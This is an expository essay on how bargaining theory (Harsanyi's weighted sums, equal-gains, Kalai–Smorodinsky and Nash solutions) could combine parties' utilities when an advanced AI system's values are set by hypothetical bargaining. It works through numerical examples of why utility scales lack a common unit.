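# Putting different parties' utilities on a common scale when AI values are set by hypothetical bargaining

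## Why different parties' utilities have no common scale

Hypothetical bargaining is one proposed way to decide whose values an advanced AI system should serve. The system's designers would ask what agreement the affected parties would reach if they negotiated over the future under good conditions, and build the system to carry it out. A party can be a person, a group such as a state, or a value system such as a moral theory. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two nations or companies that might build a powerful AI system together, and worked out which policies for it they could not jointly improve on. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement rational parties would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy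 as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, makes a related proposal, arguing that giving everyone a say is a hedge against a mistaken moral theory winning control of everything.

Setting AI values by hypothetical bargaining requires a rule that turns conflicting preferences into one outcome. Bargaining theory, which dates from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), offers several. That paper models two negotiators who have equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. It describes their preferences with a numerical utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed a few years earlier, as does most later work. These numbers represent one party's preferences well, but they have no built-in relation to anyone else's numbers, and a bargaining rule has to account for that.

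### How preferences become numbers

Suppose a party ranks three futures. In the worst, civilization dies out. In the middle one, people live well on Earth but never leave it. In the best, a flourishing civilization spreads through the galaxy. The ranking alone does not determine how the party would choose between gambles, because the party might consider the middle future nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

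Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses lotteries to assign utilities. The worst future gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. The party then chooses between the middle future for certain and a gamble that yields the best future with probability p and the worst otherwise. It takes the gamble when p is close to 1, takes the middle future when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.9, the middle future gets utility 0.9. The same procedure assigns a utility to every other future between the worst and the best.

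The numbers are useful because a theorem shows that one function can summarize every choice the party would make under risk, if its preferences meet four conditions. The party must be able to compare any two lotteries, its rankings must not run in circles, small changes in probability must not make its preferences jump, and mixing the same third lottery into both options must never reverse a preference. The party then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

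The anchors 0 and 1 were an arbitrary choice, though. Put the worst future at −40 and the best at 60, and the same indifference at p = 0.9 places the middle one at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−40) = 50. In general, if U represents a party's preferences, so does

U′ = aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b.

If U′ = aU + b and a is positive, the expected value of U′ is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so whichever lottery scores higher under U also scores higher under U′. Conversely, any two functions that represent the same preferences must be related in this way, because once someone has picked numbers for two outcomes, one of which the party prefers to the other, the party's indifference points fix the numbers for all other outcomes.

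Changing a and b doesn't affect the relative position of outcomes within one party's preferences, so the middle future is nine tenths of the way from worst to best on either scale. The distance from worst to best, whether 1 unit or 100, is arbitrary. So if utility functions are all we have, a claim such as "A cares about this more than B does" has no meaning.

Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ by a multiplication and a shift, but anyone can convert between them because both thermometers can go into the same freezing and boiling water. The construction above provides no such shared reference points for utilities. Each party's numbers come from that party's own choices among lotteries, and A's choices reveal nothing about the size of B's unit. This is true even if A cares about B, because A's choices then show only how much B's fate matters to A, measured in A's unit.

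Economists took this point seriously well before anyone applied it to AI. John Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* begins by granting that the older view of social welfare, as a sum of measurable and comparable individual utilities, had not withstood criticism from the Pareto school, whose economists worked from individual preferences without comparing them across people. The same caution appears in work on AI systems that negotiate. According to *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), people usually require a bargaining rule to give the same result when a party's utilities are rescaled because they assume that nobody can compare utilities between people.

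### The bargaining problem and a two-party example

Kibris (2008) describes how a bargaining theorist first replaces each possible agreement with the list of utilities it would give the parties, and adds the list they would get without an agreement. The theorist ignores the other details of the negotiation, so two negotiations about different things are the same problem, and get the same answer, if they lead to the same lists.

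The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could jointly reach, including by lottery. The disagreement point is the combination they get without an agreement. A party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. An outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The ideal point, or utopia point, gives each party's highest feasible utility. The parties usually cannot reach it together, because A's best outcome tends to differ from B's.

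*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes an example that shows all of these at once and can also be used to compare the bargaining rules. Parties A and B divide one unit of resources, which could be a dollar or everything a civilization could ever reach. A gets a share x, which it values at x, and B gets y = 1 − x, which it values at √y. If they don't agree, both get 0.

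The square root describes B's attitude to risk. B is indifferent between a quarter of the resources for certain and a coin flip between everything and nothing, because both have an expected utility of 0.5 (√0.25 = 0.5). A would accept the coin flip only if the sure alternative were no more than half. B's utility for a quarter share is 0.5 and A's is 0.25, but this doesn't mean that B enjoys it twice as much as A does.

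Since A's utility equals x, and B's equals √(1 − x), the efficient outcomes satisfy

u_B = √(1 − u_A), with u_A between 0 and 1.

With A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the efficient frontier is a curve that bows outward from (0, 1), where B has everything, to (1, 0), where A has everything. The feasible set is the region between the curve and the two axes. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and the ideal point is (1, 1), which lies outside the curve. Lotteries don't extend the frontier in this case. A coin flip over who gets everything yields (0.5, 0.5), while an even split yields (0.5, 0.71), which is just as good for A and better for B.

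If A's utility were written as 10x, the picture would stretch tenfold to the right but show the same divisions. The rules differ in whether they would still select the same division.

In Critch's setting the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, is concrete, since parties that cannot agree may obtain separate machines that compete with each other. In a purely hypothetical bargain, somebody has to stipulate it, for example by picking a party at random and letting it have its way, or by dividing the resources equally. The choice matters a good deal even in the small example. Random choice puts the disagreement point at (0.5, 0.5), and every division that gives B between a quarter and a half of the resources is then at least as good for both parties. Equal division puts it at (0.5, 0.71), which is already on the frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over. Choosing the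 disagreement point is a separate problem from finding a common scale, and the comparison of rules takes it as given, at (0, 0) in the example.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum, and the weights it leaves open

Harsanyi's 1955 article also contains a theorem that seems at first to rescue the idea of adding utilities up. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) restate it. Suppose that each individual maximizes expected utility, that the group (or an observer who judges on its behalf) does so too, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. For two parties it has the form

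w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B.

The geometric version is more useful for bargaining. Including lotteries makes the feasible set convex, so for any efficient point, one can draw a straight line that touches the set there and leaves the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives a pair of weights, and the efficient point maximizes the sum of the two parties' utilities with those weights. Critch proves this for a jointly owned AI. The AI can supply the lotteries by drawing a random number before it does anything else and using it to commit permanently to one of several policies. A policy is then Pareto optimal for the two owners exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

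The two versions differ in when the weights are set. In Harsanyi's theorem, the group applies one fixed set of weights to whatever options come up. In the geometric version, a rule may pick an efficient point on any grounds, and the weights can be derived afterwards, with new ones for each problem. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) holds bargaining to the stricter standard. A group that does not value randomizing for its own sake would flip a coin only between outcomes it considers equally good, and the paper criticizes Nash's solution and one of its main rivals for violating this condition. This criticism matters more to someone who wants the AI to behave like a single rational agent across many decisions than to someone who wants a single agreement.

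Both versions also assume that the parties agree on the probabilities. Critch shows that when they disagree, a fixed weighted sum is not in general efficient. If A is confident of rain and B is confident of sunshine, both will welcome a deal that gives priority to A's wishes if it rains and to B's if it does not. An efficient policy has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and shift priority over time towards whoever better predicted the machine's observations. When the parties have the same beliefs, this policy reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

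Even with shared beliefs, the theorem does not say what the weights are. In the two-party example, the division that maximizes the weighted sum satisfies

w_B / w_A = 2√y.

If B's weight is 0.6 times A's, B receives 9% of the resources. If it is 1.6 times A's, B receives 64%, and if it is at least twice A's, B receives everything. Every division that uses all the resources maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights, so the instruction to maximize a weighted sum rules out only waste.

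Equal weights have no meaning until somebody has fixed the units, so we can't settle the matter by giving the parties equal weights on the ground that they deserve equal consideration. If B's preferences are represented by 10√y instead of √y, the ratio of weights that gives B 64% falls from 1.6 to 0.16, although no preference has changed. Multiplying a utility function by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant. This is one way to see why the economist Amartya Sen, as Fleurbaey and Mongin report, criticized Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics, because the sum looks like the utilitarian's total of welfare, but its terms measure attitudes to gambles in arbitrary units.

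One way to proceed is to adopt a normalization, a rule that picks one representative utility function for each party so that the numbers can be compared, and then add the results. The other is to choose a point on the efficient frontier directly and accept whatever weights it implies. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents in distant parts of the universe, argues for the second. It also proves a result that matters for both approaches: when each party controls its own resources and the benefits add up, the parties reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities.

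Good will on both sides does not make up for the lack of a common scale. Suppose A holds a resource that is worth 3 to A or 2 to B, and B holds one that is worth 2 to A or 3 to B. If each gives the other's utility double weight, each hands over its resource and ends up with 2. If both give the two utilities equal weight, each keeps its own resource and ends up with 3.

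## Equal gains, and the shared unit of utility they require

The simplest way to share the benefits of an agreement is to give every party the same gain. The egalitarian solution starts from the disagreement point and raises all utilities by equal amounts until a further equal increase would be infeasible. The economist Ehud Kalai, who gave the rule its standard defence in 1977, described a wider family of proportional solutions, which keep the parties' gains in the same ratio, such as two to one, in every bargaining problem. The egalitarian solution is the one with a ratio of one to one.

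All of these rules compare A's gain with B's, so they need a common scale, which utility functions don't provide. Their defenders think the guarantees justify this requirement.

### What equal gains guarantee

If a new technology adds outcomes to the feasible set and removes none, no party can lose under the egalitarian solution, because the old outcome is still available and the rule only moves further along the same line of equal gains. Kıbrıs calls this property strong monotonicity. It matters for a bargain over the long-term future because the parties know little about what will turn out to be possible, and a party that could lose from new options would have a reason to oppose finding them.

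In the version of Kalai's result that Kıbrıs proves, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity and three modest conditions. The rule must not choose an outcome when another would be better for everyone, it must treat parties in identical positions the same way, and adding a constant to a party's utilities must make no real difference.

The two-party example shows how the proof works. Equal gains require x = √(1 − x), which gives A a share of 0.618 and both parties a utility of 0.618. The square with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner at (0.618, 0.618) lies under the frontier and touches it at that second corner. If the square were the whole feasible set, the parties' positions would be identical, and only the second corner would meet the first two conditions. The real feasible set contains the square, so by monotonicity neither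 party gets less than 0.618 there. Neither can get more, because the corner is on the frontier and any increase for one party would push the other below 0.618.

The square introduces the comparison between the parties, because it is a square only if equal lengths on the two axes represent equal gains. Multiplying B's utility by ten turns it into a tall rectangle, to which the condition on identical positions does not apply.

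Dropping that condition leads to the family of proportional solutions. *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) presents Alvin Roth's improved version of Kalai's theorem. Under the theorem's conditions, the outcome stays the same if everybody's utility is multiplied by the same number, but it may change if only one party's utility is multiplied. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the ratio of the parties' gains, so somebody has to choose it separately. Choosing a ratio amounts to choosing how many of B's units equal one of A's.

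Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, restates another of Kalai's arguments, about negotiating in stages. Suppose A and B first bargain over half of the resources, and equal gains give each a utility of 0.366. They then bargain over the whole unit, with the first agreement as their disagreement point. Equal gains bring each to 0.618, the same as in a single negotiation. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains, gives A 0.667 in a single negotiation but 0.607 in these two stages. Under the Nash solution, whoever decides how to divide the negotiation into stages can therefore move 6% of the resources from one party to the other.

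Rachmilevitch adds his own argument for when the parties don't yet know how large the feasible set is. They may be waiting to learn whether there is half a unit to divide or a whole one, and the talks could collapse in the meantime. Under a proportional solution, they can sign an interim contract that protects both without affecting the final division. In the example, a contract that guarantees each a utility of 0.3 (a share of 0.3 for A and 0.09 for B) leaves the final outcome at 0.366 each or 0.618 each, as before. This works even if the parties disagree about how likely the larger amount is. Rachmilevitch shows that, under a few mild conditions, only the proportional solutions always allow such a contract.

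### The rescaling test

If we write B's utility as 10√y instead of √y, equal gains require x = 10√(1 − x), so x² + 100x − 100 = 0, and A's share rises from 0.618 to 0.990. This change in notation alone cuts B's share from 0.382 to 0.010.

The rule that maximizes the plain sum of utilities is also sensitive to rescaling, but it shifts the outcome in the opposite direction. With the original numbers, x + √(1 − x) is largest when A's share, x, is 0.75. Multiplying B's utility by 10 gives it ten times the weight in the sum, so B gets everything and A's share falls to 0. The table gives A's share for other multipliers.

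| B's utility multiplied by | A's share under equal gains | A's share under the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.390 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| 1.155 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0 |

If B's utilities are multiplied by ten, B's total gain looks ten times as large, so the equal-gains rule shifts resources to A until the two gains are equal again. Each additional unit of resources also appears to benefit B ten times as much, so the rule that maximizes the sum shifts resources to B. Mistakenly scaling B's utilities too high therefore hurts B under the equal-gains rule and helps B under the sum-maximizing rule.

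The columns match only at a multiplier of about 1.155, where both rules give A two thirds. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, credits Harsanyi with showing in 1959 that there is a scale on which the two rules agree, and the outcome they agree on is the Nash solution.

No rule can satisfy strong monotonicity, ignore the unit of utility, avoid waste and treat identical positions identically all at once. Suppose A can get at most 2 and B at most 1, with a straight-line trade-off between them. Halving A's numbers makes the problem symmetric, so a rule that ignores scale must give each party half of its maximum, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If the maxima are swapped, A gets 0.5 and B gets 1. A third problem contains only the outcomes feasible in both of these. By monotonicity, B can get no more than 0.5 there because of the first problem,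 and A no more than 0.5 because of the second. But the third problem contains an outcome that gives both parties 0.67, so the rule wastes possible gains.

Bargaining theorists have often resolved this conflict against equal gains. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, finds the egalitarian solution hard to justify on behavioural grounds because it depends on scale, and concludes that strong monotonicity is too strong a requirement. This is a good objection to using the rule to predict what negotiators will do, since their choices under risk don't reveal a shared unit. It is weaker against using the rule to prescribe a fair outcome, because an arbitrator or the designers of an AI system may draw on facts about the parties beyond their choices among lotteries. The question is whether any of those facts fix a shared unit.

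### Willingness to pay

Money is the most familiar candidate for the shared unit. Rachmilevitch describes bargaining theory as split between two views, one that treats utilities as "meaningless numbers" and one that treats them as measures of willingness to pay. The second view fits cases in which a party's overall utility is v(x) + t, where v(x) is the value of its share and t is its wealth. An extra dollar then adds the same amount to each party's utility, however much money that party already has, so the dollar can serve as the unit.

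*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this approach with an example. Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Rules that ignore scale give each of them 50 tokens, because they treat a party that cares a billion times as much the same as one that writes its utility in larger numbers. If the two can pay each other, Bob can take all the tokens and give Alice half of the billion dollars, which leaves her far better off and him no worse off. Bob can buy a token from Alice at a price she gladly accepts, and the post treats this as evidence that the token is worth more to him.

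One reader objected that an equal split of the money places no value on Bob's far better exchange rate. The author replied that the billion exists only if both agree, and that the split would be different if Bob had paid heavily to acquire his ability. Another reader objected that utility is private and can't be compared between people. The author answered that a well-designed auction gives people a reason to bid what a thing is worth to them, but conceded that this works only if everyone has enough money to express their preferences.

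That concession is serious outside the example. If a billionaire offers more for a painting than a nurse does, the offers reflect their wealth as well as how much each wants the painting. And when the parties are dividing everything a civilization could ever reach, they have no separate money to trade with, because any payment would have to come out of what they are dividing.

Even an accurate measure of willingness to pay might be the wrong thing to use. Suppose A would pay ten times as much as B for a whole pie, and both value their shares linearly. Without side payments, equal gains give A one eleventh of the pie, and maximizing the sum of utilities gives A all of it. Rachmilevitch suggests reading scale invariance here as the principle of justice that a party's share should not depend on how intensely its opponent wants the pie. A related case of his is awkward for equal gains. After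 the bargain, B has a 90% chance of losing whatever it received, so its expected utility is 0.1√y. Any shared unit would reflect this because B's prospects really have changed. The first row of the table then applies, and equal gains give B more than 90% of the resources because B is so unlikely to keep them.

### The value of a marginal unit of resources

A related proposal uses no payments and sets the units so that a small extra amount of resources is worth the same to every party. It comes from a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to add up the theories' evaluations, weighted by how likely each theory is. The commenter suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory. The advantage is that the unit depends on choices people actually face, whereas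 a 0-to-1 rule depends on the best and worst outcomes conceivable under each theory.

Armstrong replied that the value of one dollar is a local property, so two very similar utility functions can get very different weights. The commenter thought this was tolerable, since most decisions concern small changes, and suggested using a broad basket of resources to handle theories that are indifferent to money. The commenter also found a worse problem, which arises when a theory's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent on it.

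Suppose someone gives 60% credence to a theory that values its share x of a budget at x, and 40% to one that values its share z at log z. If the second theory currently has a share z₀, an extra dollar is worth 1/z₀ to it, so equalizing the value of a dollar means multiplying its utility by z₀. The person then maximizes

0.6x + 0.4 z₀ log z, with x + z = 1,

and the best choice is z = (0.4/0.6) z₀, or two thirds of the current share. At the new share an extra dollar is worth more to the logarithmic theory, so its multiplier falls, and the next calculation takes away another third. Starting from half the budget, its share goes to 0.33, 0.22, 0.15 and on towards zero, although on its own terms nothing could be worse than zero. If the credences are equal, the calculation returns whatever share the theory already had. The unit then endorses every division equally and selects none.

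Measuring once and keeping the result stops the spiral, but the answer then depends on the point of measurement. In the two-party example, measuring at an even split multiplies B's utility by 1.414. The largest sum then reproduces the even split, while equal gains give A 0.732. Measuring at the disagreement point, which might seem more neutral, drives B's multiplier to zero, because B has nothing there and its marginal utility is infinitely larger than A's. In that limit, equal gains give everything to B and the largest sum gives everything to A.

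### Comparable experiences and empathetic preferences

People often compare how well others are doing without using prices. A nurse deciding which of two patients needs a painkiller more relies on their behaviour, their injuries and the similarity of their nervous systems. If different subjects can have equally intense experiences, intensity could supply the shared unit of utility.

But they may also replace the utility function. If B's enjoyment rises in proportion to its share, and the square root reflects only a dislike of risk, equal enjoyment means half the resources each, rather than the 0.618 for A that the utilities imply. The method also doesn't work when a party's preferences don't concern experiences. There are no feelings to measure in a value system that places value on wilderness nobody will ever visit, and it is unclear whose feelings would count for a state.

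Harsanyi's proposal stays closer to preferences. He asks an observer to rank situations in which the observer would be either A, with A's tastes and A's share, or B, with B's tastes and B's share. An observer who respects each party's own preferences must value these situations at αx and β√y, plus constants. Every such ranking fixes the ratio β/α, and therefore a common unit. If the observer is indifferent between being A with everything and being B with everything, and between being A with nothing and being B with nothing, the ratio is 1 and equal gains give A a share of 0.618.

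Another observer may set it at 2, which gives A 0.828. Harsanyi thought that observers who fully understood what causes people's preferences would all agree. The philosopher John Broome objected that this confuses the cause of a preference with its object. An observer can know exactly why B came to like opera and still have no view about whether it is better to be B at the opera or A at the football.

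The economist Ken Binmore calls rankings of this kind empathetic preferences. He attributes agreement on them to social evolution, in which people who settle fairness questions together for long enough come to make the same comparisons. On his account, these comparisons reflect the parties' bargaining power, so a rule of equal gains based on them would tend to give the same outcome as power alone. Parties without a common history, such as two moral theories or two distant civilizations, may have no shared comparisons.

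### The case that such comparisons have no basis

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of satisfaction between people are not scientific statements. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins found the claim repugnant but thought no observation could refute it. He considered it an ethical assumption, which economics could not establish, that people are equally capable of satisfaction.

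In 1995, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued against the view that well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied. On that view, he argued, the only way to compare two people's well-being is by where each stands between the bottom and the top of their own preference ranking, which is a poor measure of who is better off. Hausman took this as a reason to abandon the preference view of well-being. Hypothetical bargaining can't easily do the same, because it takes preferences as its input.

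In his 1955 article, Harsanyi replied to Robbins that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, we have no good reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much they feel. We rely on the same principle when we believe that other people have minds. The argument is strong for two humans with similar lives but weak for parties that differ in everything observable, and those parties are the most likely to disagree about the long-term future.

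Rachmilevitch instead suggests that if each bargaining problem involves its own set of parties, a theorist may assume that the utility numbers already come in units that capture the right comparisons between those parties. Equal gains then make sense, but the assumption provides no way to find those units.

Amartya Sen replies that comparisons needn't be exact to be useful. Someone who can't say how large B's unit is may still be sure that the right multiplier lies between a half and two. In the two-party example, that range puts A's share anywhere from 39% to 83% under equal gains, and from 0% to 94% under the largest sum.

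## The Nash solution, which needs no shared unit

A bargaining rule can also deal with arbitrary utility units by making their size irrelevant. The Nash solution does this by multiplying the parties' gains instead of comparing or adding them. Among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than no agreement, it selects the one that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the utilities at the disagreement point. With more parties, the product has one factor for each.

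In the two-party example, both disagreement utilities are 0, so the rule maximizes x√(1 − x). Giving A slightly more raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the two effects balance when x = 2(1 − x). A therefore gets two thirds of the resources and B one third, with utilities of 0.667 and 0.577.

Writing B's utility as 10√y makes every product ten times as large, so the division with the largest product stays the same. In general, multiplying A's and B's utilities by positive constants a and c multiplies every product by ac. Adding a constant to a party's utility has no effect either, because the constant is also added to the disagreement utility and cancels out of the gain.

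### Nash's four conditions

Nash derived the rule of multiplying gains by setting out conditions that an agreement between rational parties should meet and proving that only this rule meets them all.

- The parties never settle for an outcome when another feasible one would be better for both.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
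- Rescaling a party's utility leaves the chosen outcome unchanged. Nash built this into his set-up and did not list it separately.
- Removing outcomes that the parties did not choose leaves the choice unchanged (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Nash argued for the last condition on the grounds that two rational people who consider an outcome fair should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other outcomes. This condition is the most disputed of the four, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different rule from different axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.

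The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product sits at (1, 1). In the two-party example, this means multiplying A's utility by 1.5 and B's by √3. The largest product is now 1. No feasible outcome can have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a lottery mixing a little of that outcome with (1, 1) would have a product above 1.

The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line u_A + u_B = 2. Nash enclosed it in a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the line u_A = u_B. If the square were the feasible set, the first two conditions would make (1, 1) the only possible solution. The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition the solution is still (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling gives A its two thirds.

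Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the first condition can be replaced by a requirement that the parties benefit from the agreement. Suppose a rule chose an outcome z that benefits both parties, although another outcome y was better for both. Shrinking the two utility scales until y lands on z produces a smaller problem that still contains z and, for a feasible set like the example's, lies inside the original. By independence, the solution to the smaller problem is z, but by scale invariance it is a shrunken version of z, which is a contradiction.

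### The scale that the solution implies

When A's utility is rescaled to 1.5x and B's to √3 × √y, the Nash solution gives each party a gain of 1, so it is also the equal-gains outcome. The gains add up to 2, the largest feasible sum. An even split would yield 0.75 for A and 1.22 for B, for a total of 1.97, and giving everything to B would yield 1.73. B's multiplier is 1.155 times A's, the ratio at which the equal-gains and largest-sum outcomes coincided in the earlier table.

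Harsanyi had already proved this coincidence. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, turned it into a test for games in general. An outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some set of multipliers makes it both equitable (it shares the benefits fairly) and efficient (it maximizes their total).

Rachmilevitch cites his own related result for two parties. Someone unsure whether to equalize gains or maximize their sum might want every party to get at least the smaller of the two amounts these rules would give it. Among rules that ignore scale and respond smoothly to changes in the feasible set, only the Nash solution guarantees this. The earlier table shows why. In every row, a share of two thirds for A lies between the two columns or equals both, and in the row where the columns are equal, no other share is allowed. A rule that ignores scale must give the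 same answer in every row, so it must always choose two thirds. With three or more parties, no rule that ignores scale can give this guarantee.

The coincidence can also help someone who doesn't know which party they will turn out to be. Maximizing their average prospects and making the worst position as good as possible both require a common scale. The first also requires the probability of being each party, and the second a zero point for each. Given the probabilities and zero points, there is always a scale on which both approaches recommend the same outcome. That outcome maximizes the probability-weighted average of the logarithms of the parties' gains, and it is the ordinary Nash solution when the probabilities are equal. Rescaling a party's utility only adds a constant to the logarithm of its gain, which doesn't change the best outcome, so nobody has to find the scale first.

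However, this scale is a by-product of the solution and doesn't measure how much each party cares. If A and B divided half a unit of resources instead of a whole one, the Nash solution would still give A two thirds, but the multiplier on B's utility relative to A's would fall from 1.155 to 0.816, even though neither party's preferences had changed.

### Other arguments for the same rule

Terje Lensberg, in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988), replaced the disputed fourth condition with one from Harsanyi. It requires that if some parties take what the agreement gives them and leave, the others have no reason to renegotiate what remains. Suppose a third party, C, values its share at z, and everyone gets 0 without agreement. The Nash solution gives A 0.4, B 0.2 and C 0.4. If C leaves with its 0.4, A and B have 0.6 to divide, and the Nash solution again gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Lensberg proved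 that, for any number of parties, only the Nash solution satisfies this condition together with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment.

Models of the negotiation itself also support the Nash solution. Nash tried this approach in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). In a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1982, the parties take turns proposing a division. The other party can accept or make a counter-offer, and in one version each rejection carries a risk that the talks collapse. Each proposer offers just enough that the other does as well by accepting as by refusing. If the risk is 10%, A gets 0.701 when A makes the first offer and 0.631 when B does. At 1%, the figures are 0.670 and 0.663. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the risk approaches zero.

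This result is good evidence about what two patient negotiators would do. According to *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), no comparable model for more than two players has become standard. A hypothetical bargain has no talks that could collapse, so the model supports the Nash solution only if the hypothetical agreement is meant to match what actual bargaining would produce.

Johannes Treutlein makes a different argument in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. His distant agents can never communicate, but each wants to act on the same compromise as the others. They need a Schelling point, an option each agent chooses because it expects the others to choose it too. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is simple, follows from several plausible sets of axioms, and is likely to be the first rule that other civilizations discover. His literature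 searches found more than ten times as many papers on bargaining models for the Nash solution as for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he concedes that Nash's fame and head start may explain some of the difference. The argument is less relevant to the designers of an AI system, who can announce a rule instead of guessing which one others will choose.

### Strength of preference, risk and the disagreement point

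The most common complaint about the Nash solution is that it doesn't account for how strongly a party cares. Suppose there are only two options, the parties disagree about which is better, and each party's disagreement utility is that of its worse option. The Nash solution is then a fair coin flip, even if one party would be mildly disappointed to lose and the other devastated. With only two options, a party's preferences are the same whether losing would mildly disappoint it or devastate it.

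With more options, the rule does respond to what each party cares about most. Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. The table lists their goods and what each good is worth to Bill and to Jack.

| Good | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
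| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Under the Nash solution, Bill keeps only the box and Jack keeps only the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Dividing Bill's numbers by 12 and Jack's by 5 gives the implied scale, on which every good goes to the person who values it more. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack in the table, but 0.17 and 0.20 after rescaling, so Jack gets it.

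This answers the complaint as far as is possible using only the parties' preferences. Someone who believes one party has more at stake overall will still object to the coin flip, but needs a shared unit to support that belief.

The second complaint is that the rule penalizes aversion to risk. If B valued its share at y to the power of 0.1, which represents a much stronger dislike of gambles than the square root, the Nash solution would cut B's share from a third to an eleventh. B would therefore have a reason to hide how risk-averse it is. This outcome makes sense in a real negotiation, because a party that fears a breakdown will concede more to avoid one, and the more risk-averse player also gets less in Rasmusen's model. The outcome is harder to defend when the bargaining is hypothetical and can't break down.

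Defenders can point out, though, that the Nash solution gives each of n parties at least 1/n of its largest possible gain, so everyone does at least as well as in a lottery that lets a randomly chosen party decide everything. In the two-party example, B gets 0.577, compared with 0.5 from such a lottery. But the guarantee covers utility, not resources, so it offers very risk-averse parties little protection. A party with the 0.1 exponent reaches half its maximum utility with a thousandth of the resources.

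A third objection to the Nash solution is that a party can end up with less after the feasible set grows. Every rule that ignores scale, wastes nothing and treats identical positions identically has this defect, as the earlier argument about strong monotonicity showed.

The most serious problem is the disagreement point, which largely determines each party's bargaining strength when there is no common scale. In the two-party example, multiplying all of A's utilities by a million doesn't change A's share, but raising only its disagreement utility from 0 to 0.2 raises the share from 0.667 to 0.733. If B can threaten to destroy something A already has, and this lowers A's disagreement utility to −1, A's share falls to a third. If the threat lowers it to −2, A gets nothing.

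In 1953 Nash proposed letting the parties choose their threats strategically. Treutlein shows that this can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. He doubts that coercion should count among agents who can't make explicit threats, but regards the right disagreement point as an open question. The designers of an AI system have to stipulate that point and could exclude threats, but their stipulation would influence the outcome much as the choice of a unit does under equal gains.

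### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true also lacks a common scale. The most popular approach, known as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, is to add up the theories' evaluations weighted by credence, which requires a shared unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore what happens if the theories bargain instead. Their version of the Nash solution raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it, so with credences p₁ and p₂ it maximizes

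(gain of theory 1)^p₁ × (gain of theory 2)^p₂.

The exponents also handle duplicates. If someone lists a theory twice and splits its credence between the copies, the exponents add up to the original one and the outcome stays the same. Without credences, a duplicate can change the outcome. In one of Treutlein's cases, two parties with the same utility function divide a surplus with a third party whose utility function is different, and the Nash solution gives the pair two thirds of it. He thinks this is right, since the pair really are two parties. But when the parties are value systems, their number may depend on how someone chose to divide them up.

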